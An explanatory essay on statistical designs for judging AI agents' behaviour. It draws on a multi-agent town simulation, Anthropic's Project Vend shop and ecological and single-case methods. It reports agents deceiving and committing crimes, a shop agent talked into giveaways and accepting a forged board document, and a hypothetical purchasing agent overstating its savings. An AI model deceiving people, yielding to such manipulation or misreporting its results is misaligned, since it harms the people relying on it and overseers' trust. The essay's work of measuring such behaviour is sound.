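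One agent's crimes can cause another's. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no violations in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world it committed three, all against Flora on Day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home. In another mixed world with a more peaceful Flora, Kade might have committed none.

Counts of actions can mislead even for one agent. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the logs for deception, and it flagged 29 actions in the Claude world. They note that these came from only about six episodes, because a false claim sent to five agents is flagged five times. The crime counts are also somewhat uncertain, since the paper's table lists 28 arsons by Flora but its description of the same campaign gives 56.

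### Changes in behaviour between worlds

Akkil and colleagues also compare each model's violation rate in its own world with its rate in the mixed world. Grok's fell from 4.6% to 0.4% and Gemini's from 5.3% to 4.2%. Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%, and GPT-5-mini's from 0.4% to 0.5%. They call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the agents around it.

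The idea is plausible, and the episode with Kade and Flora shows that agents can respond to each other's crimes. The rates are much weaker evidence. Claude's entire increase comes from three actions by Kade. Gemini's decrease is 1.1 points, while individual Gemini agents in the mixed world differed by more than 7 points.

The fall in Grok's rate is large, but the two worlds differed in more than the mix of models. In the all-Grok world, Grok agents filled all ten roles, including Anchor and Flora, which were involved in the first fights. In the mixed world, Gemini agents had those two roles. The all-Grok world also lasted only about four days, so its rate covers a shorter and perhaps more violent period. A test of normative drift would need several mixed worlds, each with its own random assignment of models to roles.

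Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. They point out that Kade's role had a violation rate of 0.07% with Claude in the mixed world and 3.6% with Grok in the all-Grok world. This compares only one agent with one other, and the two were in different worlds.

### Repeated runs and what the researchers claim

The study's main defence is that Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times. They report that the numbers varied but the overall outcome of each condition was consistent. The published figures describe one representative run per condition.

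This is real evidence, but it could have been much stronger. If there were four worlds per model, and all the Grok worlds collapsed while none of the Claude worlds did, a permutation test with the world as the unit would give a p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03. With three worlds per model, it would be 0.10. Readers can't do this calculation because the paper doesn't report the number of runs or the result of each. A small table of survivors and crimes per run would have been more useful for comparing models than tens of thousands of logged actions.

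"Consistent" is also a loose standard, because the researchers assigned the outcome labels themselves. They describe the GPT-5-mini world as dysfunctional, a category that requires an intact population, although all ten of its agents died. They define collapse as the loss of more than half the agents before the end, which happened in both the GPT-5-mini world and the mixed world, yet they gave neither that label. If the labels are this flexible, two quite different runs could receive the same one.

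Akkil and colleagues don't commit pseudoreplication in Hurlbert's strict sense, because they apply no significance tests to the differences between worlds. They make no statistical claims about how the models rank, and they ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. Hurlbert asks for this kind of disclaimer from researchers who have only one experimental unit per treatment.

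They are less careful elsewhere. When they introduce their count of crimes, they write that a high count under identical rules shows that the tendency towards coercion comes from the model, but a single world can't establish that.

Some conclusions are still reasonable. The Claude world had no crimes in 15 days, while the Grok world destroyed itself within four. Since the repeated runs apparently agreed, it would be surprising if ten new Grok 4.1 Fast agents in this town were as peaceful as ten new Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. As with the fertilised lakes in Canada, this conclusion rests on the size of the difference. The gap between Gemini's 5.3% and Grok's 4.6% is too small to support a similar conclusion, because another pair of runs could easily reverse it. The conclusion about Claude and Grok also doesn't extend to other settings. Few workplaces give instructions like the town's, which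 list punching among the ways to gain influence while adding that violence is criminal.

Running more worlds need not take more computing. Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had diverged within the first week and that their final outcomes were essentially fixed by then. Two one-week worlds per model would have taken about as much computing as one 15-day world, and would have given at least a rough idea of how much worlds with the same model differ. However, each world would have been observed for less time. Flora's arson grew from three buildings on Day 4 to twelve on Day 12, and a one-week world would have ended before it reached that scale.

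## Before-and-after records of a single agent

An operator with only one agent can compare its record before and after a change, such as a new model or a new tool. Both halves of the record come from the same agent, so differences between agents don't affect the result. But anything else that changed over the same months could also explain the result. The best-documented example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

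### Project Vend's two phases

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices for a small fridge and some baskets, and took requests from employees over Slack. According to Anthropic, it lost money in the first phase, in early 2025. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that almost everyone qualified for the employee discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but brought them back within days.

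Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase. The table lists the main changes.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes | Also a web browser, a customer database, purchase costs in the inventory, payment links and reminders |
| Procedures | Often quoted prices without research | Prompted to check prices and delivery times first |
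| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, and Clothius, which made custom merchandise |
| Locations | One in San Francisco | Two machines in San Francisco, one in New York, one in London |

In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders say they also split Claudius into parallel branches, one for each conversation, that shared some memory.

The shop did much better in phase two, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After the CEO agent arrived, the shop gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO agent turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many as it turned down.

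These figures don't show whether the CEO agent saved money. Suppose a shop gives 100 discounts of $5 and 20 refunds of $20 in a month, which costs it $900. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the cost rises to $1,300. Anthropic also gives changes in the number of refunds and discounts, not in their rate per sale. If sales doubled over the same period, three times as many refunds would mean the refund rate rose by only 50%.

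### What might explain the improvement

Anthropic thinks the procedures were among the most effective changes. It doubts that the CEO agent helped, and suggests the business may have started to make money despite it. These are informed judgements, but the changes overlapped, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases aren't cleanly separated because it kept revising the setup throughout.

The newer models probably contributed. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs the same simulated vending machine for a year, five times. Claude Opus 4.7 finished with an average of about $10,900 and GPT-6 Astra with about $15,500. Only the model changes between these runs, so the model alone can make a large difference to a simulated shop's profits. The difference could be much larger or smaller in a real office, since simulated customers don't spend months trying to get free snacks.

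Anthropic's chart of profits combines all the shops, so new locations could have raised the profits even if nothing improved in San Francisco. If all three cities sold the same amount, and San Francisco kept losing 5% on its sales while New York and London each made 15%, the combined margin would be about 8%.

Anthropic also says it helped that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, although they moved on to other tricks. Claudius would then have given away less even if it was as likely as before to give in when pressed.

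Some evidence for this explanation comes from the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where Anthropic let reporters test the setups from both phases. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). When the CEO agent received a fake document in which the board suspended its authority, it accepted the decision, and everything was free again. The phase-two setup was therefore still easy to exploit under enough pressure. It may have been harder to exploit than the phase-one setup, but this test can't show whether it was, because reporters who had already beaten one version knew more about how to beat the next.

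Later reports have the same problem. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break another Andon Labs agent, Vendo. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and a forged letter from a hotel didn't change its response. The journalists, the requests and the agent all differed from those in the newsroom test, and Claudius had refused orders for sensitive items even in phase one, so Vendo's refusals are weak evidence of progress.

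Researchers can rule out some explanations by checking the logs for the steps between a change and its supposed effect. After Anthropic introduced the procedures, Claudius quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, as it should have if the procedures worked. If the CEO agent had worked by enforcing discipline, it should have refused most requests for leniency, but it approved nearly nine in ten. The evidence that the procedures helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that the CEO agent did, even though both changes preceded the improvement.

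### Whether it is still the same agent

Since an agent is one running copy of a model, Claudius on Sonnet 3.7 and Claudius on Sonnet 4.5 are two agents with the same name. Splitting Claudius into branches makes it debatable whether two is the right count.

The answer matters only for some conclusions. Someone deciding whether to keep the shop open can treat the shop as the unit and a new model as an event in its history, much as a firm remains the same firm when it replaces its manager. Someone who wants to know how often Claudius gives in to pressure can't pool the two phases, because different weights produced the behaviour in each. The old record is still evidence about the customers and any notes the new model inherited, but only the record since the replacement is evidence about the new model's own dispositions.

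New tools and instructions can also change an agent's dispositions, so operators need a dated list of every change and shouldn't rely on their own memory. For example, Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that phase one of Project Vend ran on Sonnet 3.5, while Anthropic says it ran on Sonnet 3.7.

### Interrupted time series

Comparing the average before a change with the average after it assumes that the average would otherwise have stayed the same. Researchers in medicine and public policy often replace this with a weaker assumption, that the earlier trend would have continued. An interrupted time series is a series of regular measurements with a change at a known date. The usual analysis is a regression that allows both the level and the slope to change at that date:

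profit in week t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂A + b₃A(t − T) + error

T is the week of the change, and A is 0 before it and 1 from then on. Here b₀ is the starting level, b₁ is the weekly trend before the change, b₂ is the immediate jump in profit, and b₃ is the change in the weekly trend.

A shop might lose $100 in its first week and then improve by $5 a week without any help, perhaps because its customers are losing interest in tricking it. If the owner installs a new model after 20 weeks and it makes no difference, the weekly average over the next 20 weeks is still $100 higher than over the first 20. The regression captures this whole increase in b₁ and correctly estimates b₂ and b₃ at about zero.

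The regression can still mislead if the gradual change doesn't follow a straight line. If customers lose interest quickly at first and then more slowly, profits will improve steeply and then level off. The regression will extend the steep early improvement forward, so the new model may appear to have made the trend worse.

A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish the effect of the new model from the effect of anything else that happened in the same week. Anthropic made at least eight separate changes to Project Vend, counting two model upgrades, three new machines, two new agents and the customer database. A regression with a jump and a slope for each change would have to estimate 18 coefficients from less than a year of weekly profits, and it couldn't separate the effects of changes made in the same week.

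### Regression to the mean

Owners tend to intervene when results are bad, which makes almost any intervention look effective. Suppose a shop's weekly profits are independent and vary around zero with a standard deviation of $100. The worst of its first 20 weeks will show a loss of about $187 on average. If the owner replaces the model after a week like that, the following week will be about $187 better on average, even if the new model is exactly as good as the old one. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because an extremely bad result is partly bad luck, and bad luck usually doesn't repeat.

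In Project Vend, Claudius told customers on 1 April 2025 that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It soon returned to normal, and Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. An owner who had rewritten the instructions that morning would probably have been misled into crediting the new wording for the recovery.

The steepest fall in the shop's value during phase one came from a purchase of metal cubes that Claudius then sold at a loss. Without another such purchase, the following months would have looked better even if Anthropic had changed nothing. This can't explain the whole improvement, though, since Claudius also gave discounts and free items throughout phase one.

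### False effects from autocorrelation

A supplier deal that goes wrong may reduce an agent's profits for several weeks, so profits in successive weeks are correlated. If researchers ignore this autocorrelation when they compare average profits before and after a change, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate will have a rate of about 26% when the correlation between successive weeks is 0.5, and about 51% when it is 0.8. Recording more weeks doesn't reduce these rates.

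Corrections such as Newey–West standard errors need a long record. A cruder check is to repeat the analysis with false dates. If the regression shows an equally large jump in weeks when nobody changed anything, the jump at the real date is not good evidence of an effect.

### One affected site and one control

Ecologists often have to assess a change that happens only once, such as the opening of a power plant. *Environmental Impact Assessment* (Stewart-Oaten, Murdoch and Parker, 1986) describes a method, called before-after-control-impact (BACI), that compares the affected site with a similar site nearby. Researchers sample both sites on the same dates, many times before the plant opens and many times after.

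Each date contributes one number, the difference between the two sites. If X₁ⱼ is the abundance of a species at the affected site on date j, and X₂ⱼ is its abundance at the control site, then

Dⱼ = X₁ⱼ − X₂ⱼ = m + e₁ⱼ − e₂ⱼ

Here m is the average difference between the sites, and e₁ⱼ and e₂ⱼ are the chance deviations at each site on that date. The species doesn't have to be equally abundant at both sites, because m includes any constant difference between them. A storm that affects both sites equally doesn't change D. The estimated effect of the plant is the average of D after the opening minus the average before it, and a t-test can compare the two sets of differences.

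Stewart-Oaten and colleagues wrote partly in reply to Hurlbert, who had argued that significance tests can't show the effect of a discharge when there is one affected site and one control. They agreed with him about designs with a single sampling date before the change and a single date after it. They disagreed mainly about the target of inference. An experiment on power plants in general would need many sites, with plants assigned to them at random, but regulators usually want to know what one plant did to one place.

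The same is true of an office that wants to know whether an upgrade helped its own shop. The result wouldn't apply to other shops. Andon Labs also runs a street shop in San Francisco, which Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes as having no customers and losing money fast.

### The assumptions behind the differences

The comparison assumes that the average difference between the sites would stay constant without the plant. This fails if a good season doubles the population at both sites, since the difference then doubles too. Taking logarithms often solves the problem, because doubling adds the same amount to every logarithm. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues tested this on nine years of counts of a small arthropod near the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, all from before the plant's new units started up. The differences in the raw counts clearly grew with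 abundance (p < 0.0001), but the differences in the logarithms showed no statistically significant trend with abundance (p = 0.16).

Taking logarithms does not help if the difference between the two sites was already trending up or down. Near San Onofre, the differences for one species of worm were falling during the 30 months before start-up. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues advise leaving such a species out of the analysis, because any correction requires a guess about how the trend would have continued.

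The differences must also be independent from one date to the next, though the abundances need not be, since a slow change that affects both sites equally cancels out. They reasoned that only large, local and long-lasting chance events cause serious problems, and considered such events unlikely for most species in the open ocean, where currents mix the water and animals from nearby soon replace those that are lost.

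I expect agents with memories to violate this assumption much more often. A false supplier price in one shop's notes doesn't affect the other shop, which has its own notes, but it may affect the first shop's sales for months because no natural process removes it. If such an error occurred shortly after an upgrade, its effect would look just like an effect of the upgrade.

Underwood (1994), in *On beyond BACI*, calls any conclusion from a single control "illogical". Two places can drift apart for many reasons, and with one control a researcher can't tell how far such places normally drift apart. Underwood recommends comparing the affected site with several controls. If nine unchanged shops diverge from one another by up to 6 percentage points and the upgraded shop diverges from them by 15, the upgrade is a much more plausible cause.

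Calling the use of a single control "illogical" seems too strong, since one control still removes the effects of events that both places share. But Stewart-Oaten and colleagues accept that a large local event at the wrong time would be very hard to detect from the data. Such events are probably common for agents, so Underwood's advice is safer.

Underwood's designs can also detect a change in how much a population varies, even if its average stays the same. Similarly, a new model might earn the same average profit as the old one but have far fewer disastrous weeks.

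### Whole-lake experiments

Ecologists who change whole lakes have the same difficulty, because they can rarely experiment on more than a few. In 1985 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues moved most of the adult bass from Peter Lake in Michigan to nearby Tuesday Lake, and moved minnows the other way. They left a third lake, Paul Lake, unchanged for comparison. They expected the larger plankton animals in Tuesday Lake to multiply once there were fewer minnows, and to eat more of the algae. The larger animals did become more common, and the algae declined.

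A chance event could have reduced the algae, but it would be less likely to produce the whole predicted sequence. Researchers can do a similar check with agent logs, for example by looking at the prices that Claudius quoted after Anthropic introduced the procedures. The check is more convincing if the researcher writes down the expected steps in advance.

In 1989 Carpenter and colleagues published randomised intervention analysis, a test for such experiments that uses the same differences between a changed lake and an unchanged one. The researcher calculates how much the average difference shifted after the intervention, then shuffles the dates many times and records how often the shuffled data give a shift at least as large. The test doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve, but it treats the dates as interchangeable, so autocorrelation can still produce false effects. Based on their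 simulations, Carpenter and colleagues suggested treating a p-value below 0.01 as if it were below 0.05 when autocorrelation is substantial. They also stressed that the test can only show a non-random change in the lake, and that attributing the change to the intervention requires ecological evidence.

### Synthetic controls

Sometimes no single control resembles the affected unit, but a weighted average of several does. Economists call this average a synthetic control. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used one in 2010 to study a California anti-smoking law that took effect in 1989. They weighted other states so that the average closely matched California's cigarette sales and related characteristics before the law. They then used the same weights to estimate what California's sales would have been without it. By 2000, actual sales were about 26 packs per person per year lower than this estimate.

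To judge whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the analysis for each of the 38 other states as if it had passed the law. California's gap was the largest of the 39 relative to the earlier mismatch between each state and its synthetic version. If every state had been equally likely to pass the law, the probability of this would be 1 in 39, or about 0.026.

Andon Labs might be able to do something similar, since its founders told Latent Space that most AI laboratories now have a vending machine run by a copy of Claudius. But with nine other machines, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10. The other machines would also have to stay unchanged, and a company that improves its software would normally want to update all of them.

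### A shop with an unchanged twin

Project Vend would have been easier to interpret if Anthropic had kept a second shop on the phase-one setup. In a hypothetical version, two shops with the same model, tools and instructions open in the same office. After 20 weeks, the researchers toss a coin to decide which one gets a new model, so they can't choose a shop because it has just had a bad run. They change nothing else for another 20 weeks and count how many of every 100 customer requests end in a free item.

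| | Weeks 1–20 | Weeks 21–40 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded shop | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| Unchanged twin | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Difference | 2 | −3 | −5 |

After its upgrade, the shop gave away 9 fewer free items per 100 requests. The twin's record suggests that the number would have fallen by 4 anyway, perhaps because customers grew tired of asking, so the new model would account for the other 5.

If the weekly difference between the shops has a standard deviation of 4 items and the weeks are independent, the 95% margin of error is about ±2.6 items. If successive weekly differences have a correlation of 0.5, the 40 weeks give only as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the margin grows to about ±4.8. The new model's effect could then be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 10 items.

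The two shops must not affect each other, which is difficult in one office. Customers who want free snacks may move to the twin once the upgraded shop starts turning them down. The twin would then give away more, and the upgrade would look better than it is. Putting the twin in another city would prevent this, but its customers might lose interest at a different rate. Stewart-Oaten and colleagues describe the same compromise for power plants, where the control site has to be close enough to have the same weather but far enough away that the discharge doesn't reach it.

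According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. Both would operate in the same market on the same days, but unless the AI also dealt with real customers, the comparison would not test how it responds when people try to talk it into giving away stock.

Underwood's objection would still apply with a single twin. The new model might account for the 5 items, or the twin might have written an unusually generous refund policy into its notes in week 22. Three or four unchanged shops would give some idea of how often such changes happen without a new model. With only one shop, the researchers could instead switch between the old and new models several times, as long as the effects of one didn't carry over to the other.

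## Experiments on a single case

In a single-case experiment, the researcher turns a condition on and off within one unit, which serves as its own comparison. For example, if a shop's owner switches between an old and a new model several times, and profits rise and fall with each switch, any other explanation would have to involve an event that coincided with every switch.

Psychologists and special-education researchers have run single-case experiments for decades, often because they had too few patients or pupils for a group study. Doctors use a version called an N-of-1 trial to find out which treatment works for one patient. The result applies to the case studied and may not hold for others.

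### Reversal designs

Researchers usually call the normal condition A and the treatment B. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* (Tanious and Onghena, 2019) explains that each switch between them gives one opportunity to show an effect. An AB design has one, ABA has two, and ABAB has three, the usual minimum.

One example is a 35-year-old woman with attention and memory problems after a brain injury. Her therapists alternated standard occupational therapy (A) with a structured programme for processing information (B). They scored how well she performed tasks each day, for six days in each phase.

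| Phase | A | B | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 30% | 64% | 54% | 86% |

Her score rose each time the programme began. But when the therapists stopped it, the score fell by only 9 points and stayed far above the original 30%. She may have kept some of what she had learned, or she may have been recovering anyway.

A reversal design works best when behaviour returns to its earlier level once the treatment stops, as it might after a drug leaves the body. It works poorly for teaching, because people can't deliberately unlearn a skill. The researcher also has to withdraw a treatment that seems to help, which is hard to justify if the behaviour harms anyone.

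### Multiple baselines

A multiple-baseline design tests a treatment without withdrawing it. The researcher follows several units at once and starts the treatment at a different time in each. Suppose three offices with separate purchasing agents introduce an honesty instruction in weeks 7, 12 and 17. If overstatements fall in each office just after its own start date, and not in the offices still waiting, the instruction is the likely cause. An outside event in week 7, such as a change in the suppliers' pricing, would probably have affected all three.

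The series can also be three behaviours of one unit. An office with a single agent could tell it in week 7 to start checking its claims about savings, in week 12 those about delivery dates and in week 17 those about product quality. The weakness is that an agent that has learned to check savings may start checking delivery dates before it is told to, and the early improvement would look like the effect of an outside event. Such spread seems quite likely for instructions about honesty, so separate agents are a better choice if the office has them. They must not share notes or a group chat, or the effect could spread between them as well.

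### Alternating conditions and N-of-1 trials

In an alternating design, the researcher switches conditions every session, day or week, often in random order. Slow changes, such as a new season or a gradual drift in the agent's habits, then affect both conditions about equally.

*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes an N-of-1 trial of sleep deprivation with eight three-day periods. In some periods, the participant slept at most four hours on the first night, then at least six hours on the next two nights to recover. In the others, the participant slept at least six hours every night. The recovery nights are a washout, a gap that lets the effect of one condition fade before the next begins.

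The first analysis found that sleep deprivation raised blood glucose by about 1% (p = 0.023). After the researchers added other predictors to their statistical model, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). With only eight periods, the conclusion depended on which model they used.

Carryover, an effect that persists after its condition has ended, is the main threat to alternating designs. If one night of bad sleep raised blood glucose for a week, glucose would be higher in both conditions, and the comparison would miss most of the effect. Rapid switching also can't reveal effects that take months to develop.

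### The Clearinghouse standards

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), a US Department of Education programme that reviews research on teaching, has the most detailed standards for these designs. Version 5.0 of its handbook is still in use, along with the current *Study Review Protocol*.

Most importantly, a study must have at least three opportunities to show the effect, at three different times. The handbook calls this number a professional convention. The table gives the other main requirements.

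| Design | Structure | Data points for the highest rating | Data points for a rating "with reservations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | At least four phases | Six in the first baseline, five in each later phase | Three per phase |
| Multiple baseline | At least three series with different start times | Six in each baseline, five in each treatment phase | Three per phase |
| Alternating | Normally no more than two points in a row from one condition | Five per condition | Four per condition |

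The researcher must also control the timing of the switches and publish the individual data points, not just averages. In a multiple-baseline study, units still waiting for treatment must have data at or after the time another unit starts treatment. Otherwise nobody can check that the waiting units stayed the same.

A reversal study cannot get the highest rating if behaviour was already improving before the treatment, or did not return far enough towards its original level when the treatment stopped. Reviewers judge the return by pairing every data point from the first baseline with every point from the later one. If the later point is better in more than 85% of the pairs (counting ties as half), the study can at best meet the standards with reservations. The handbook calls the 85% threshold "relatively arbitrary and novel".

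### The objection to a fixed minimum

Special-education researchers objected to the standard of five data points per phase in version 4.0 of the handbook. Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman (2019), in *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs*, argue that the right number depends on how much the behaviour varies. A pupil who can't add fractions will probably fail every test, and school records may already show this, so three tests are enough.

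They also think longer baselines can do harm. Repeated failure may bore or discourage pupils, and if their scores fall as a result, the later teaching will look more effective than it was. And when a child is biting other children, it is unethical to wait for two more data points. Harris and colleagues suggest that the rule came from experts who mostly studied behaviour such as eye contact, which an observer can record five times much faster than a pupil can write five argumentative essays.

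Version 5.0 raised the minimum for the first baseline to six data points, but it also accepts any phase with three or more identical data points. This answers part of the objection, since a pupil who scores zero three times needs no further tests.

For agents, the minimum is more likely to be too low. An agent that overstates its savings in 5% of sessions has a 74% chance of getting through six sessions without doing so, and an 86% chance of getting through three. If each session were a data point, three sessions without an overstatement would qualify as a phase without variation, and reviewers would treat the agent's behaviour as known. Each data point should therefore summarise many sessions, such as a week's work. Repeated testing presumably doesn't bore an agent, but an agent with a memory could record that someone keeps testing it.

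### Typical size and autocorrelation

*Characteristics of single-case designs used to assess intervention effects in 2008* (Shadish and Sullivan, 2011) covers every usable single-case study published in 2008 in 21 psychology and education journals. The 113 studies included 411 cases, mostly individual people. Counting each outcome for each case separately gave 809 designs.

More than half of these (54%) were multiple-baseline designs. Another 8% were reversals, 8% were alternating designs, and most of the rest combined several types. The median study had three cases, and the median design had 20 data points. Among designs other than alternating ones, only about half had five or more points in the first baseline, so many would have failed the Clearinghouse's requirement.

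The average lag-one autocorrelation was −0.04, which suggests that dependence between observations is harmless. But estimates from short series are too low, because the regression lines that Shadish and Sullivan fitted to each phase absorb part of any slow rise or fall. They corrected each estimate with the formula

corrected autocorrelation = (t × r + 4)/(t − 3)

Here r is the original estimate (not the intraclass correlation), t is the number of data points, and 4 is the number of quantities in the regression. With 20 data points, an estimate of zero becomes 4/17, or about 0.24.

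After correction, the average autocorrelation was 0.20. It was 0.32 for multiple-baseline designs, 0.19 for reversals and about zero for alternating designs. With an autocorrelation of 0.32, 20 data points are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Shadish and Sullivan call the correction approximate, and in 18 cases it gave values above 1, which are impossible. The estimates also varied widely between designs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular unit.

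### Judging graphs by eye

Many single-case researchers decide whether a treatment worked by looking at a graph of the results. They reason that an effect large enough to matter will be visible, and that careful judges will ignore doubtful ones.

In *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, Matyas and Greenwood (1990) asked 37 postgraduate students taking a course in single-case design to judge 27 AB charts. The charts showed simulated data with set levels of effect size, random variation and autocorrelation (0, 0.3 or 0.6). On charts with no effect, 16% to 84% of judgements were false alarms. The students missed real effects at most 22% of the time. False alarms were more common with positive autocorrelation, as they are in statistical tests that ignore it.

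The 84% figure probably overstates the problem. The study used only one chart for each of its 27 combinations of settings, so the chart behind that figure may have been unusually misleading. The equation used to generate the charts also added a slight rise whenever there was autocorrelation. In later tests with a corrected equation and 20 charts per condition, participants still raised false alarms in about 33% of judgements without autocorrelation and 49% with an autocorrelation of 0.3. Graduate students trained in single-case methods did about as well as other adults.

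### Randomisation tests

*Power of a randomization test* explains that time-series models that allow for autocorrelation need more data than most single-case studies have. A randomisation test doesn't need such a model if the researcher chose the schedule at random.

Suppose an office gives its agent an instruction in five of ten weeks, picking the order at random from the 252 possible ones. The researcher calculates the difference in results between weeks with and without the instruction, then recalculates it for all 252 orders, keeping each week's result fixed. The one-sided p-value is the share of orders that give a difference at least as large as the actual one in the predicted direction. If the actual order alone gives the largest difference, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004.

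The number of possible schedules limits how small the p-value can be, as the table shows.

| What chance decides | Possible schedules | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which five of ten weeks get the instruction | 252 | 0.004 |
| The same, with no more than two weeks in a row alike | 84 | 0.012 |
| One start date out of ten | 10 | 0.10 |
| Which of three agents gets which of three start dates | 6 | 0.17 |
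| Which of four agents gets which of four start dates | 24 | 0.042 |

If an office chooses one start date at random from ten, its p-value can't fall below 0.10, even if it records thousands of sessions. A three-unit multiple-baseline study can earn the Clearinghouse's highest rating, but if only the order of the units is random, its p-value can't fall below about 0.17. *Single case intervention research in the health sciences* recommends randomising the start dates as well as the order. With four agents and three possible dates for each place in the order, there would be 24 × 3⁴, or 1,944, possible schedules.

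The test is valid only if the schedule was actually drawn at random. For the woman with the brain injury, Tanious and Onghena calculate the difference between conditions for all 455 ABAB schedules that divide 24 days into phases of at least three days. The actual schedule gave the largest difference, so they report a p-value of 1/455, or 0.002. But they chose that set of schedules themselves, to illustrate the method on published data. The actual schedule had four phases of exactly six days, which looks planned rather than random. If the therapists never considered the other 454 schedules, the p-value has no clear meaning.

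Waiting until behaviour is fairly consistent before changing conditions causes a similar problem. The textbook chapter *Single-Subject Research* describes this as common practice. It makes a change in behaviour easier to see, but the start date then depends on the data. A researcher can still wait for steady behaviour, then draw the start date at random from the next ten days.

The hypothesis under test is also very strict. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) notes that randomisation tests are exact for a sharp null hypothesis, which is that the treatment made no difference to any unit, and that they remain valid with a single treated unit. In a single-case experiment the weeks are the units, so the hypothesis is that every week would have gone the same under any schedule. Autocorrelation can't cause extra false alarms under this hypothesis, because a run of bad weeks would have occurred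 anyway and chance alone decided which of them got the instruction. However, autocorrelation can still make a real effect harder to detect.

A small p-value is therefore evidence that the instruction had some effect. It doesn't show how large the effect was, or whether the effect was the same every week. An instruction that made no difference at first but caused problems a week later could also produce a significant result.

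*Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (2024) argues that a researcher can estimate an effect for one individual without randomisation by assuming some form of stationarity. That assumption may be reasonable for a patient with a stable chronic illness, but it is much more doubtful for an agent that rewrites its own notes, and drawing a schedule at random takes almost no effort.

### An experiment on a purchasing agent

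Suppose an office wants to know whether a weekly review reduces overstated results. Every Monday, it instructs the agent to compare the previous week's reports with the invoices and list any errors. The original purchasing agent would be a poor subject because it overstated its savings only about once a week. A better subject would be a busier agent that makes 40 purchases without a discount each week and overstates the saving in about eight of them.

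The office draws five of the next ten weeks at random for the review. In the other weeks the agent gets an equally long instruction to tidy its supplier list, so that the conditions don't differ in the amount of extra work. An auditor who doesn't know which week is which checks every report. These are the invented results:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
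| Review | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Overstated reports | 5 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 7 |

The average is 4.2 overstated reports in weeks with a review and 8.0 in weeks without one. Only 3 of the 252 possible orders give a difference this large in favour of the review, so the p-value is 0.012.

The office should also check the auditor. The What Works Clearinghouse asks for a second observer on at least 20% of the data points, who must agree with the first at least 80% of the time or reach a kappa of 0.60. Kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is the better measure here because only 61 of the 400 reports are overstated. A second auditor who approved every report without reading it would agree with the first on 85% of them, but the kappa would be zero.

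### Carryover through memory

The calculation assumed that a review affects only its own week, which is unlikely if the agent keeps notes. After the review in week 1, the agent might write itself a note, "check the invoice before reporting a saving", and read it every day from then on. If the note kept the count near four in all ten weeks, the two conditions would have similar averages, and the office would drop an instruction that worked.

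Carryover can also exaggerate a benefit. If the agent noted that the Monday review would catch any mistakes, it might become less careful in the weeks without one. The review would then seem more helpful than it would be in an office that had never used it.

In medicine, the usual remedy for carryover between conditions is a washout, a period without treatment. This works because the body clears a drug or recovers from a bad night without help. A line in an agent's memory file can stay there until the agent or someone else deletes it, so a week without treatment may not remove its effect. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (Liang and Recht, 2023) gives estimates and confidence intervals for effects that build up and persist. But the method assumes that the system responds the same way at all times and that it is linear, meaning that doubling the treatment doubles the effect. An agent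 with a memory file may not meet these assumptions, since a second copy of the same note may add nothing and deleting one line may end the effect at once.

### Resetting and copying the agent

Unlike a clinician with a patient, the office can save the agent's memory before the experiment and restore it every Monday, so that each week starts from the same notes. The results in the table would then be free of carryover through the notes.

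A full reset would also erase information the agent needs for its work, such as which orders are still open. The office could keep orders and invoices in a database and restore only the agent's own notes. Even then, some effects could persist outside the agent. The agent might model new reports on old ones in the database, and a manager who has seen a list of errors may ask harder questions the following week.

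Copying the agent each Monday would allow a comparison within the same week. Both copies would handle the same purchases, one with the review and one without. Only one copy could place real orders, though, so the other would have to work in a simulation without real replies from suppliers. Experimenters should toss a coin to choose which copy places the real orders.

A weekly reset also limits the experiment to measuring a review's effect in its first week on an agent with one particular set of notes. A review may work mainly by improving those notes over several months, and resetting them would remove that benefit.

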